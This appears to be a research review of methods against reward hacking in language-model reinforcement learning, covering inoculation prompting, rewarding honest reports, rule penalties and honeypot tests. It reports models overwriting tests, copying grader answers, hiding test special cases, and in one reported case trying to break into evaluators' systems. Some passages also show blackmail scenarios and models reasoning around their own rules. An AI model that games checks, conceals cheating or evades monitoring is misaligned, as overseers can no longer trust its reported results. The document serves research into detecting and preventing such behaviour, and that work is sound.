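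In RL, the model generates its own training examples, so a permissive prompt also changes how often exploits appear. If 15 of 16 rollouts cheat successfully and one fails, each exploit gets an advantage of 0.26. If all 16 succeed by cheating, every advantage is zero. A prompt that produces the exploit from the start therefore gives RL little to reinforce, which may protect the model. But it also leaves few honest solutions to reinforce, so the model may learn less about the task.

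### Results from reinforcement learning

The table compares the results of four RL experiments with inoculation prompts. A dash means that the main results do not cover that outcome.

| Experiment | Cheating during training | Cheating after removing the text | Other misconduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic game, March 2026 | Near 100% | Almost none | – |
| Coding puzzles, December 2025 | – | Low in some runs, almost complete in others | – |
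| Coding puzzles, October 2026 | – | 23–45% | – |
| Coding problems with wrong tests, September 2026 | About 100% | – | About as low as in models that never cheated |

For the arithmetic game in *Countdown-Code*, the researchers ended the training prompt with a sentence telling the model that it could override the checking function and would pass if it did. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B both overrode the function almost every time, and both almost stopped cheating once the researchers removed the sentence. Honest performance fell early in training and only partly recovered.

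The December 2025 benchmark by Wong and colleagues used the puzzles whose tests Qwen3-4B can overwrite. The inoculation prompt that gave the best protection told the model to pass the tests and described the loophole, but it also reduced performance on the puzzles the most.

In October 2026, Zhao and colleagues trained the same model with the same loophole, again using a prompt that described and permitted the exploit. They ran the training three times and tested the resulting models under four system prompts that did not permit it. The table shows the share of answers in which the model cheated, followed by the share in which it solved the puzzle.

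| Prompt at test time | Ordinary GRPO | Inoculation prompting | Persona-preserving regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Expert Python programmer" | 49.8% / 45.4% | 42.7% / 39.1% | 0.2% / 44.2% |
| None | 41.8% / 43.3% | 23.3% / 40.0% | 0.0% / 45.1% |
| "Helpful assistant" | 54.7% / 43.3% | 45.1% / 39.6% | 0.0% / 42.7% |
| Instruction not to hack | 53.6% / 44.0% | 39.1% / 37.8% | 0.0% / 44.9% |

Inoculation reduced cheating under every prompt, but the difference was often smaller than the variation between runs. With no system prompt, the standard deviation was 17.4 points. The inoculated models also lost most of the accuracy that RL usually adds, and under two of the prompts they did worse than the untrained model.

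Several differences between the experiments might explain why inoculation worked so much better in the arithmetic game:

- **Earlier exposure to cheating.** The models in the arithmetic game had seen cheating examples in preliminary training, so they could probably act on the permission at once. Qwen3-4B almost never overwrote the tests before RL. If it at first ignored the permission, RL had to teach it the exploit, and that learning may not have stayed tied to the prompt.
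- **The position of the text.** *Countdown-Code* put the permission in the user's message, and the other two studies put it in the system prompt. Wichers and colleagues found early on that the user's message did less damage to a model's abilities.
- **The learning rate.** It was more than 20 times higher in the study by Zhao and colleagues than in *Countdown-Code*. Larger updates might change behaviour under many prompts at once.
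- **Chance.** Runs in the December benchmark ended very differently, so the clean result for two models in the arithmetic game may partly reflect luck.

None of these experiments varied one factor at a time, so the explanations remain guesses. The complexity of the exploit may also matter. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) cites earlier evidence that complex behaviours need more specific inoculation prompts, whereas all three experiments involved exploits that one sentence could describe.

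The evidence on other misconduct is also mixed. Anthropic found in 2025 that inoculation prevented it, and Jose and Stastny later found the same. When Golechha and colleagues tried to reproduce Anthropic's result, a prompt that asked for hacking produced the highest average rate of misalignment. But they agreed with a commenter that misalignment was too rare and the uncertainty too large to say much about it.

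### Protecting the default persona

Zhao and colleagues also propose a theory of why some behaviour stays tied to its training prompt. They suggest that a model has a *default persona*, the helpful assistant it adopts without a system prompt, and that this persona influences its behaviour under every other prompt. Training under a prompt that evokes something close to the default persona would change that persona, so the new behaviour would appear under other prompts too. The behaviour would spread less if the training prompt evoked a very different character.

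To test the theory, they fed a model 10,000 web texts under each of 15 system prompts. They averaged the model's internal activity for each prompt and measured its distance from the average with no system prompt. They then fine-tuned two models on four behaviours, including reward hacking, under every prompt, producing 120 trained models. The greater a training prompt's distance from the no-prompt average, the more the behaviour depended on that prompt, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B.

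The researchers also deliberately moved a prompt closer to the default. After fine-tuning under a "playful mentor" prompt, the model hacked 18.5 points more often under that prompt than under others. The difference disappeared when, before this fine-tuning, they trained the model to respond to the prompt as it would without any system prompt. Inoculation may also have had disappointing results because a prompt that permits cheating but otherwise reads like an ordinary request for code is close to the default, though the study did not measure how close its inoculation prompt was.

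Their own method, *persona-preserving regularisation*, trains the model under one prompt and protects its behaviour under another. During RL, the model solves puzzles under the "expert programmer" prompt and earns rewards as usual. It also responds without a system prompt, and the training program penalises it there for departing from the original model. The quantity to minimise is

L = L_RL(s_train) + w × KL(current model ‖ original model, with no system prompt)

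where s_train is the training prompt and w sets the strength of the penalty. Unlike an ordinary KL penalty, this one leaves the model free to change under the training prompt.

With w = 0.05, the model cheated in at most 0.2 percent of its answers under each of the four test prompts and kept most of the accuracy gained through ordinary RL. With a weaker penalty, w = 0.01, it cheated in at most 0.7 percent of its answers under those prompts, but in 7.6 percent when the prompt described the exploit and permitted it.

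Surprisingly, the model did not cheat even under its training prompt, where the penalty does not apply. Zhao and colleagues suggest that protecting the default persona also makes the exploit less likely under other prompts, so RL has fewer chances to sample and reinforce it. Their fine-tuning experiments support this. When the training examples demonstrated the exploit, Qwen3-4B trained with the penalty still hacked in 74.2 percent of its answers under the training prompt, but in only 10.7 percent under other prompts. Without the penalty, it hacked in about 69 percent under both.

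If RL did discover the exploit, the method might produce a model that cheats only under its training prompt. In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a model on risky financial advice with a random code string in the prompt. The penalty cut misaligned answers from 49.3 to 4.6 percent when the string was absent, but left them at about 61 percent when it was present. A developer who tested such a model only under other prompts could miss the problem. The RL result also comes from one small model, one easily described exploit and 200 updates.

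### Documents that approve of reward hacking

An inoculation prompt has to be present throughout the training it is meant to affect. Jose and Stastny asked whether developers could instead convince a model beforehand that reward hacking is acceptable, so that learning to hack later would not lead to other misconduct.

Researchers used synthetic document finetuning to train Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and patch vulnerabilities. The model then went through RL on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so a correct solution would normally fail. The model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran or by returning the outputs the tests expected.

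The documents seemed to work. The model approved of reward hacking when asked about it, defended that view in debates, and judged its own hacks more favourably than the original model did. But it also learned to hack sooner, usually within 10 to 15 training steps, and then became more misaligned than models that learned to hack without the documents.

The misalignment score averaged ten measures, including cooperation with harmful requests and willingness to frame a colleague for a violation. The four runs with the documents scored from 0.37 to 0.55, and the five without them scored from 0.25 to 0.36. In a permutation test, the probability of a separation this clear arising by chance was 0.8 percent. Models with an inoculation prompt and no documents also learned to hack in nearly every rollout, but their scores stayed close to those of models that had never learned to hack.

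Jose and Stastny think the documents failed because they had to override the model's existing association between reward hacking and bad behaviour. A different set of documents did create a new association. They described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences, and with them, a model that learned to hack gave more consequentialist answers to ethical questions. Without those documents, learning to hack made little difference to the answers.

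The experiment used one model and one environment, and documents more specific to that environment's exploits might have worked better. The documents contained little text compared with the training that companies use to shape a model's values. Still, a model's stated approval of hacking poorly predicted what it would learn from hacking. Developers who give a model such documents also risk making the exploit easier to find, because the documents explain how hacks work and encourage them.

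### Inventing a word for the exploit

Anyone who types an inoculation prompt, or something like it, into the deployed model may bring back the unwanted behaviour. Africa and Holmes therefore replace the English text with a new token that users cannot type. They first freeze the model and train only the token, using about a thousand pairs of answers, one with the behaviour and one without, until the model associates the token with the behaviour. They then fine-tune the model on a mix of bad examples, with the token as the whole system prompt, and good examples without the token. They delete the token before deployment.

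They compared this with an ordinary English inoculation prompt that also came with good examples. On a dataset of reward hacks, the two methods reduced exploits about equally when the prompt didn't ask for them. In Qwen3.6-27B, the score for gaming a measure fell from 78 out of 100 without inoculation to 17 with the English prompt and 15 with the new token. The token worked better when someone typed the English prompt or a close variant. Then 14.7 percent of answers to unrelated questions were misaligned after English inoculation, compared with 1.6 percent after training with the token.

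The results were less consistent for models that learned to return the outputs expected by visible tests. Typing the English request brought this behaviour back in 10.4 percent of one model's answers but 73.7 percent of another's. The method did not work for sycophancy or harassment. Africa and Holmes conclude that the method hides the behaviour behind an input that users cannot reach, rather than deleting it. In two of three models, an attacker with access to the weights could find other text that brought some of the behaviour back. They tested the method only with supervised fine-tuning, so its effect on exploits that a model discovers during RL is unknown.

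### Describing the grader

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) presents another variant, in which each training example includes an accurate description of the grader's weaknesses. At deployment, the prompt describes a strict grader instead, and the model should adjust its behaviour accordingly.

One experiment used RL on simple addition problems, where the model had to judge whether a user's answer was right. Correctly rejecting a wrong answer earned a reward of 1, and agreeing with it earned a reward of s, which varied between 0.5 and 1.5. Sycophancy earned more whenever s was above 1. A label in the prompt gave the grader's suggestibility, meaning how easily it could be swayed. At test time, the label was set to 0 percent, lower than any value in training.

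The model then agreed with 21.6 percent of wrong answers on average, compared with 47.9 percent after training without labels and 47.6 percent after training with randomly shuffled labels. Six of the nine runs in that average learned to use the label, and three remained sycophantic. The researchers have not tried the method on coding exploits, where they might not know the grader's weaknesses well enough to describe them.

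Even when this method succeeds, it trains the model to seek reward. Good behaviour at deployment then depends on the model believing the label. A capable model might notice that nobody is grading it, or that the real grader is weaker than the one described in the prompt.

### Permission does not reduce the search

Inoculation prompting is meant to keep a model from using exploits in deployment. It does not stop the model from looking for them during training, and may encourage it to look more. In *Countdown-Code*, inoculation brought cheating close to 100 percent during training, while the prohibitions kept it below 20 percent. Jose and Stastny also warn that inoculation prompts can speed up reward hacking.

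A prompt that describes an exploit can teach it to a model that would never have found it, as happened with the GPT-OSS models in Golechha and colleagues' experiments. As with gradient routing, an agent with access to real systems could do damage during training.

The prompts in these RL experiments mostly pointed to exploits the researchers already knew about. To cover unknown ones, a developer would need broader wording, such as permission to pass the tests by any available means. Training would then reward the model for finding new loopholes, and the model could get better at finding them. These experiments did not test whether a model trained this way stops looking for loopholes once the prompt no longer permits it.

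Developers can avoid some of this by using different prompts for writing the rollouts and for learning from them. Wichers and colleagues proposed a version of their method for RL in which the model writes its rollouts under the ordinary prompt and the training program adds the permission only for the update. *Recontextualization*, a related method that Africa and Holmes describe, goes further and has the model write its answers under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour. Exploits should then appear less often than with open permission. The prompt used for the update omits the prohibition, so the update does not teach the model to disobey it. But the model could still find exploits in a long enough run.

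According to Africa and Holmes, Anthropic used inoculation prompting in high-risk parts of the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview, the model whose training the company had to roll back.

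## Rewarding honest reports and teaching the model why not to cheat

If a grader rewards only success, an honest report gets no extra reward on a task that has no honest solution. Suppose the tests for a coding puzzle contradict its description, so correct code always fails. In one of 16 rollouts scored as before, the model overwrites the tests and gets a reward of 3.5. The other fifteen rollouts get 0.5 each, whether the model admits that its code fails, explains what is wrong with the tests or falsely says that everything works. The rollout with the exploit gets an advantage of 3.87, and each of the others gets −0.26.

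Tasks that looked impossible contributed to the Hugging Face break-in. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. According to Hochberg, those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board.

### Paying for honest reports

Developers can reward the model for being honest on such tasks, whether it reports that the task is broken, points out a loophole or admits that it has failed. Hochberg describes how OpenAI is responding to the break-in by expanding its graders so that a model can also earn reward by recognising that a task is broken, asking what was meant or stopping safely.

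If the tests are sound, the grader can easily check an admission of failure by running them. A model can prove that a loophole exists by submitting a worthless answer that passes. A claim that a task has no honest solution is much harder to check, unless the model can point to a contradiction or a missing file.

The reward for an accurate report also has to be high enough relative to the reward for an exploit. Suppose the group contains one exploit, one accurate report and fourteen failures. If the report receives 3.5, the same reward as passing the tests, the report and the exploit each get an advantage of 2.65. If the report receives 2.0, its advantage is 1.54 and the exploit's is 3.44, so training makes both more likely but favours the exploit.

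### Hochberg's payoff model

Hochberg's November 2026 paper on penalties and concealment works out how large the payment has to be. In its model, an agent can work honestly, cheat openly, cheat in a concealed way or report that the task is unsolvable. Training makes an action more common whenever it pays more than the average of the agent's current actions. Completing a task earns 1, and the other quantities are:

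- w, the agent's estimate of the probability that the task has no honest solution
- e, the cost of honest work on a solvable task
- k, the cost of cheating, and c, the extra cost of concealing it
- d₀ and d_K, the probabilities that the monitor detects open and concealed cheating
- r, the reward for a report
- σ, the share of reports that the developer checks; a report that turns out to be false earns nothing

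Honest work succeeds only if the task is solvable, so its average payoff is (1 − w)(1 − e) whatever the developer does about cheating. The table gives the average payoffs of the other three actions before the developer responds to the cheating and under three possible responses.

| Action | No response | Penalise detected cheating | Remove the reward for cheating | Penalise and pay for reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
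| Open cheating | 1 − k | 1 − d₀ − k | −k | 1 − d₀ − k |
| Concealed cheating | 1 − c − k | 1 − d_K − c − k | −c − k | 1 − d_K − c − k |
| Report | 0 | 0 | 0 | r[1 − σ(1 − w)] |

A report that a task is unsolvable is true with probability w, in which case it earns r. If the report is false, which has probability 1 − w, it earns r only if the developer doesn't check it, which has probability 1 − σ. The expected reward for reporting is therefore r[w + (1 − w)(1 − σ)], which simplifies to r[1 − σ(1 − w)].

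Reporting therefore beats concealed cheating when

r[1 − σ(1 − w)] > 1 − d_K − c − k

If the agent knows that the task is unsolvable, w is 1 and the left side is r. The report reward must then exceed the payoff of concealed cheating or open cheating, whichever is higher.

In Hochberg's example, e is 0.05, k is 0.01, c is 0.02, d₀ is 0.9 and d_K is 0.1. The developer gives reports a full reward of 1 and checks 20 percent of them.

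| Action | No response | Penalise detected cheating | Remove the reward for cheating | Penalise and pay for reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work, solvable task | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Honest work, unsolvable task | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Open cheating | 0.99 | 0.09 | −0.01 | 0.09 |
| Concealed cheating | 0.97 | 0.87 | −0.03 | 0.87 |
| Report, solvable task | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Report, unsolvable task | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

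If the developer only penalizes cheating, concealed cheating is still the agent's best choice on unsolvable tasks. Removing the reward for cheating fixes this only if the developer finds every loophole that gives reward. If some remain, a reward above 0.87 for honest reports makes honesty the best choice on tasks the agent knows are unsolvable. Better monitoring lowers that threshold, for example to 0.70 with three independent monitors that each catch 10 percent of concealed cheating.

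### False reports on solvable tasks

A reward close to that of a real solution tempts the agent to report tasks it could have solved. On a task that it knows to be solvable, a false report earns r(1 − σ) and honest work earns 1 − e, so the developer has to check at least

σ = 1 − (1 − e)/r

of the reports. In the example that is 5 percent. The agent is often unsure, though, and then the checks have a side effect. With 20 percent of reports checked, the agent works honestly if it puts the chance that the task is unsolvable below about 8 percent, and reports if it puts the chance above 35 percent. In between, a report is risky enough that concealed cheating pays best.

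Checking only 14 percent of reports removes that middle range, but the agent then reports every task it thinks has more than an 8 percent chance of being unsolvable, including many that have solutions. The right share to check also depends on how much concealed cheating the monitor misses, so the developer can't calculate it from the monitor's flags.

The figures are optimistic for hard tasks, because honest work on a solvable task always succeeds in Hochberg's model. If it succeeds only 20 percent of the time, as on the coding puzzles at the start of training, its average payoff falls from 0.95 to 0.15. The developer would then have to check more than 85 percent of reports to keep false ones from having a higher average payoff. Adding a penalty for false reports would reduce the number of checks needed, but GRPO would weaken a large, rare penalty, as it does the penalties from rare audits.

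A report can also be technically accurate but useless. Claude Mythos Preview exploited a reward meant to encourage honesty by adding excessive disclaimers, which suggests that models may learn whatever wording a grader of reports accepts.

### Why the order of the rewards matters

Rewarding reports more than cheating may not be enough if cheating is already common. Hochberg simulated training with a very small neural network that used the same weights for solvable and unsolvable tasks. When the penalty and the report reward were introduced at the same time, 50 of 100 runs still ended in concealed cheating on unsolvable tasks, even though reports earned more reward. When separate networks handled the two kinds of task, only 4 of 100 runs did.

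The shared weights probably explain the difference. On solvable tasks, which make up 70 percent of the total, a report earns less reward than honest work, so training on them makes reports rarer on unsolvable tasks too. By the time reporting would increase the reward, the network rarely produces reports, so training has few to reinforce. With Adam, a standard method for updating weights, all 50 runs ended in concealed cheating.

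Rewarding reports before introducing the penalty avoided the problem in 98 of 100 runs. When Hochberg tried an entropy bonus, reporting also prevailed in all ten runs, but some concealed cheating remained on both kinds of task. These networks had eight hidden units and four possible actions, so the proportions are weak evidence about language models. But in language models too, a rare honest action may never get enough reinforcement to become common.

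### Testing for false reports with secure tasks

A February 2026 forum post, *Reporting Tasks as Reward-Hackable*, sets out a detailed way to pay for reports of loopholes. The model can call a tool to report that a task is hackable, and an accepted report earns slightly more than passing the test, perhaps 110 percent of the usual reward. The procedure has several safeguards:

1. The model explains the exploit and submits two short answers that both deserve to fail. They differ by a few lines, and only the one with the exploit passes.
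2. Several language model judges check the report, and a person then confirms any report they accept. Developers repair the environment or withdraw it.
3. If the judges reject a report, the model gets the task again without the option to report it. The judges inspect the new answer for the exploit that the model described.
4. Developers mix in some tasks that they believe to be secure, including very difficult ones. A report on one of these suggests that the model is over-reporting, and may lead to a penalty or the loss of the reporting option.
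5. Developers also mix in tasks with a known loophole. If the model passes one, they check whether it cheated, and penalise it severely if it did.

The post describes the scheme as untested. Its pair of answers is promising evidence, because the grader shows whether the exploit works. The pair doesn't help when a task is impossible but has no loophole. The secure tasks are useful only if they really are secure. Otherwise, the developers would punish an accurate report of an exploit they had missed. A model that learned to recognise these tasks could also report truthfully on them and falsely elsewhere.

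The bonus causes another problem under GRPO. If fifteen rollouts solve a hackable task honestly and one gets the 110 percent reward for reporting it, the report gets an advantage of 3.87 and the honest solutions get −0.26. Because GRPO normalizes rewards within each group, even a small bonus makes training discourage honest solutions on that task. Giving reports and solutions the same reward would avoid this.

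Even with that change, the scheme rewards the model for looking for loopholes. The post acknowledges that this could make the model better at hacking, but suggests that asking for reports in the training prompt should limit how far the habit spreads, by the same logic as inoculation prompting. A model that looks for loopholes to report them is safer than one that uses them, but it still looks for them, and nobody has tested what it would do in deployment without a reward for reports.

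### An instruction that ended cheating in 280 attempts

Models can sometimes report a conflict honestly without further training. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave seven models 20 small Python tasks, each with a written specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. For example, a palindrome checker was supposed to ignore case and punctuation, but one test required it to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama".

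The instructions asked for code that followed the specification, prohibited changes to the test file, and said the task would be accepted when all the tests passed. Ozer and Nti counted an attempt as cheating if the model edited the tests or wrote code that passed the test contradicting the specification. In October 2026, they repeated the tasks with two sentences added to the instructions. These gave the specification priority, told the model to leave a contradictory test failing and explain the conflict, and said that such a report was an acceptable outcome.

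| Model | Cheated under the original instructions | Explained the conflict clearly when cheating | Cheated with the priority stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 of 120 | – | 0 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 of 120 | – | 0 of 40 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 of 120 | 19 of 103 | 0 of 40 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 of 120 | 30 of 83 | 0 of 40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 of 120 | 23 of 78 | 0 of 40 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 of 120 | 0 of 120 | 0 of 40 |
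| Kimi K3 | 83 of 120 | 70 of 83 | 0 of 40 |

The original runs also included threats of shutdown and notices that a human auditor would review every change. In the original runs that otherwise matched the new ones, the five models that cheated did so 88 percent of the time. When the priority was stated, the models never cheated in 280 attempts, and in 279 they left the test failing and reported the conflict. Ozer and Nti added this condition after their planned experiment, but an effect this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

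The models could therefore have finished these tasks honestly. In 97 percent of the attempts in which they cheated, they recognised the conflict in their reasoning. Some of the original behaviour may have come from reasonable uncertainty about which of two conflicting instructions mattered more. That excuse is weaker for models that hid their choice, such as Gemini, which added special cases for the faulty tests and never clearly explained the conflict.

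The experiment compared the same models with and without the instruction and involved no training, so the result doesn't show that anyone had removed a tendency to cheat. The instruction described the exact conflict and the right response to it. A developer can't write such an instruction for loopholes that nobody has anticipated, and the tasks didn't test whether the models would look for such loopholes.

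Kimi's results also complicate the plan to reward reports. Kimi often cheated and then described to the user exactly what it had done. If a grader rewarded the disclosure and also accepted the code, training would reinforce both the cheating and the disclosure. The reward has to depend on the model reporting the problem instead of exploiting it.

### Teaching the reasons for good conduct

Developers might need fewer special instructions and rewards if they taught the model to understand why it should not cheat. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on other kinds of misconduct, mainly in fictional scenarios where an AI agent could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a colleague for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 percent of these scenarios on average.

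| Training data | Stage | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| About 10,000 examples of an AI declining similar temptations (30 million tokens) | Supervised fine-tuning | Misconduct fell from 22 to 15 percent |
| Similar scenarios, with answers that discuss values and ethics (30 million tokens) | Supervised fine-tuning | Misconduct fell from 22 to about 3 percent |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma (3 million tokens) | Supervised fine-tuning | Misconduct fell from 22 to about 1 percent |
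| Documents about Claude's constitution, with stories about well-behaved AIs | Training on documents, then on ordinary chats | Blackmail fell from 65 to 19 percent |
| Harmful chat requests with varied instructions and tools the model didn't need | RL | Misconduct fell somewhat faster during training |

The advice data are the most interesting because they look least like the tests. The user faces the dilemma, and the model only gives advice. Claude drafted each answer and then revised it to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave. A model trained on the unrevised answers still misbehaved 19 percent of the time. Training thus taught the model much more with carefully reasoned answers than with answers that merely avoided bad advice.

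In a separate experiment with a smaller model, the benefits of the constitution documents also lasted through RL on tasks designed to reward harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged. Kutasov and colleagues did not test new reward hacks, and say they don't believe these methods would reduce the risk of a model learning to hack in environments that encourage it.

Early versions of *MiMo-V2.6*, a released model, tended to hack rewards, so its developers took a related approach and added alignment examples in mid-training, a stage between general pretraining and RL. They found that this improved the model's alignment, but they also repaired environments and audited rollouts, so its later conduct can't be attributed to the examples alone. The content of such data needs care, because Anthropic found earlier that training on documents that only discuss Claude's tendency to hack rewards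 could make the behaviour either more or less common.

### When RL rewards the opposite lesson

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested whether the effects of such training last through RL that rewards cheating. They taught gpt-oss-20b a constitution with five rules, one of which was never to game an evaluation. The training used synthetic documents, then example answers, then 60 steps of RL in which a language model judged how well each answer followed the constitution. One version of the constitution presented the rules as binding simply because it assigned them. Another justified them by an underlying value, loyalty to American interests.

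The researchers then trained the models in some of the hackable coding environments built by Yudelson, Ivanov and Greenblatt, and evaluated them on held-out coding tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions. On one set of these tasks, the ordinary gpt-oss-20b's hacking rate rose from 3 to 38 percent. The models with a constitution also learned to hack, and the reason given for the rules made no clear difference. Mixing questions about the constitution into about a quarter of the RL data didn't help either.

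The earlier lessons still had some effect. On short writing tasks with gameable scoring, which looked nothing like the coding environments, the models with a constitution still hacked about half as often as the ordinary one. But on one set of coding tasks, monitors caught a smaller share of their hacks. The researchers think these models tended to hack on tasks where hacks are harder to spot, so they didn't necessarily hide their cheating better.

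In a parallel experiment, RL rewarded the models for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. The models with a constitution began 92 percent of their harmful answers by reasoning that their rules did not apply, for instance because a weapon was "just a small weapon", compared with 34 percent for the ordinary model. Training had apparently left the rules in place but taught the models to find reasons why they did not apply.

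Both experiments used one small model, with one training run per constitution. All the coding environments were hackable, which is much worse than a developer should expect in practice. The constitution questions were single exchanges, so practice following the rules during long coding tasks might work better. Still, this is the most direct test of the approach against new reward hacks, and explaining the rules did not prevent the model from learning to cheat.

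### Penalising broken rules across varied tasks

In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, Shen (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen3.5-4B to follow rules without giving it reasons for them. The training took place in simulated workplaces where the model could finish the task properly but could earn more by breaking a rule. In one, it completed computing jobs under a limit on requests to an outside service, and it could do more useful work by exceeding the limit. In another, it repaired software and could publish an out-of-date test report instead of a current one. The prompt always stated the rules.

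Stating the rules did not stop the model from learning to break them when RL rewarded only the task score. Even when only a quarter of the training tasks let the model raise its score by breaking a rule, it eventually did so in 97.9 percent of test attempts on the request-limit task. This is a reason to doubt that a model would keep following a clear instruction, like the one in Ozer and Nti's experiment, if training kept rewarding the opposite.

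Shen's remedy subtracts a fixed penalty, λ, if the record of the rollout shows any violation:

reward = task score − λ × (1 if the model broke a rule, otherwise 0)

λ has to exceed the gap between the best score available by breaking a rule and the best score available without breaking one for rule-following to earn the most reward. If those scores are 0.9 and 0.7, any λ above 0.2 is enough. Shen used λ = 1. The table shows how often the model finished the task without breaking a rule. The last three rows cover kinds of workflow that the model had not trained on.

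| Test | Before RL | Task score only | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on requests | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| Evidence rules that change during the task | 67.2% | 53.1% | 89.1% |
| The same kind of rules in a public-service setting | 27.1% | 33.3% | 45.8% |
| Changing evidence rules and changing permissions | 42.2% | 45.3% | 56.3% |

The penalised model also used wider limits when the prompt allowed them, so it had not simply become overcautious. On the request-limit task, its work score with wider permission was 0.965 out of 1, up from 0.834 before RL.

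Transfer was weaker in other cases. On new budgeting tasks, a model trained only on software reports committed profitable violations less often than the task-trained one (27 versus 45 percent), but it broke some rule in 63 percent of attempts, the same as before RL. Adding the penalty after a model had already learned to break rules also helped only partly. On the request-limit task, the model still broke rules in 34 of 48 attempts, compared with 44 when training continued without the penalty.

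These tests cover new ways to break rules, so they are more relevant to unseen exploits than the tests in *Teaching Claude Why*. But the prompt spelled out every rule, and the penalty relied on a complete record of violations. For an unknown loophole, a developer has no rule to state and no such record. The study therefore shows that a model can learn to respect unfamiliar rules when they are stated, but it does not show whether the model would avoid a loophole that no rule mentions.

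### Does good conduct depend on recognising a test?

A model might behave well only when it recognises that someone is testing its conduct. A coding task with a faulty grader doesn't look like such a test, so the model wouldn't behave well there, and training could reinforce an exploit.

Ozer and Nti's results fit this worry. Before the coding tasks, they gave the same models written dilemmas that offered an honest option and a shortcut. GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 each faced 200 dilemmas and never chose the shortcut, but GPT-5.6 Sol then cheated in 86 percent of its coding attempts and Kimi K3 in 69 percent. When GPT-5.6 explained its refusals while imagining human impulses, it gave moral reasons in 88 of 100 cases, but these stated principles were almost useless for predicting what it would do when a test kept it from finishing a task.

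Kutasov and colleagues similarly found that training on scenarios close to their tests lowered the measured rate of misconduct without improving behaviour on a broader, held-out assessment. They consider such training risky because it barely reduces misconduct but makes it harder to detect.

A model may also learn good conduct in conversations but fail to apply it to coding tools, even if it never considers whether it is being tested. Claude 4's safety training consisted almost entirely of chats without tools, and adding tool descriptions to such chats improved behaviour in agent scenarios. Similarly, in Khursheed and colleagues' experiment, the rule against gaming evaluations kept some of its effect on short written tasks but did not stop hacking in code.

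The two explanations call for different remedies. More varied training should help if the model has learned good conduct too narrowly, as it did for Claude, but if the model recognises tests, such training may only teach it to recognise more of them. The advice data offer some evidence against the second explanation, because they improved behaviour in scenarios that looked quite different. The models in those experiments had finished pretraining before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so their pretraining data could not have included it, though they might still have recognised it as artificial. Ozer and Nti tried to measure how often their models suspected a test, but neither their human coder nor their model judges could detect this reliably.

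## Testing whether a model has stopped looking for exploits

Developers usually check a countermeasure by measuring how often the trained model still uses known exploits. A model that has stopped looking for exploits would score close to zero, but so would one that has switched to exploits the test does not detect, as in Ward and colleagues' arithmetic game, or one that behaves well only when it recognises a test.

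The table shows what each kind of model would probably do in several kinds of test.

| Test | Has stopped looking | Uses exploits that ordinary tests miss | Behaves well only when it recognises a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known exploits | Rarely cheats | Rarely cheats | Rarely cheats |
| Held-out exploits | Rarely cheats | Often cheats | Rarely cheats if the task looks like a test |
| Impossible tasks | Fails | Often passes | Fails if the task looks like a test |
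| Counting attempts as well as successes | Few attempts | Many attempts | Few attempts if the task looks like a test |
| Same task with and without a mention of testing | No difference | Little difference | Cheats less when the prompt mentions testing |

### Held-out exploits and honeypots

Testers can separate a model's ability to find loopholes from its inclination to look for them by testing it on held-out exploits both with and without asking it to look, as EleutherAI did.

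The held-out exploit types need to work differently from the ones in training. If developers have penalised overwriting run_tests(), a task in which the model can overwrite a function with another name is hardly a new test. An answer key two folders away is a better test, because the model has to look for it.

Many such tests use a *honeypot*, a task with a planted loophole. Because the testers know where the loophole is, a program can detect its use, for instance by recording whether the model opened a certain file. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) planted detectable loopholes in Terminal Bench, a set of realistic coding and command-line tasks, and varied how much the prompt revealed about them. This lets testers check whether a prompt that discourages cheating also works against exploits it does not mention.

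A honeypot can miss a model that ignores the planted loophole and exploits a different flaw, so testers also need a more general detector. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three detectors on programming problems: unit tests hidden from the model, a language model judge, and a check for edits to the test files. The judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and the hidden tests added very little, but a new kind of exploit may well be ambiguous.

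### Impossible tasks

If a task has no honest solution, any pass is an exploit, so testers don't need to know in advance how a model might cheat. ImpossibleBench, a 2025 set of coding tasks, works this way. But a model might cheat only when it has no honest way to succeed, so developers also need tests with solvable tasks. The tasks in the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* are solvable and include processing data and speeding up programs.

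The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) accidentally ran an impossible test when it misconfigured a cybersecurity task. The model tried to get into the institute's evaluation systems by writing code and running it on an outside internet service. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage, but according to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, it could have succeeded if those systems had been less secure.

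### Counting attempts as well as successes

To find out whether a model still looks for exploits, testers have to record what it tries, including exploits that fail or that it did not need. A test that counts only passes would record a failed exploit attempt as an ordinary failure.

The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* scores correctness and cheating separately. In one task, a model has to extract certain identifiers from a 50-megabyte log file, which takes about eight steps. OpenAI's o3 listed the files in the task folder, found the grader's precomputed answers, and copied them in two steps. Its answer was correct, so the exploit was visible only in the record of opened files.

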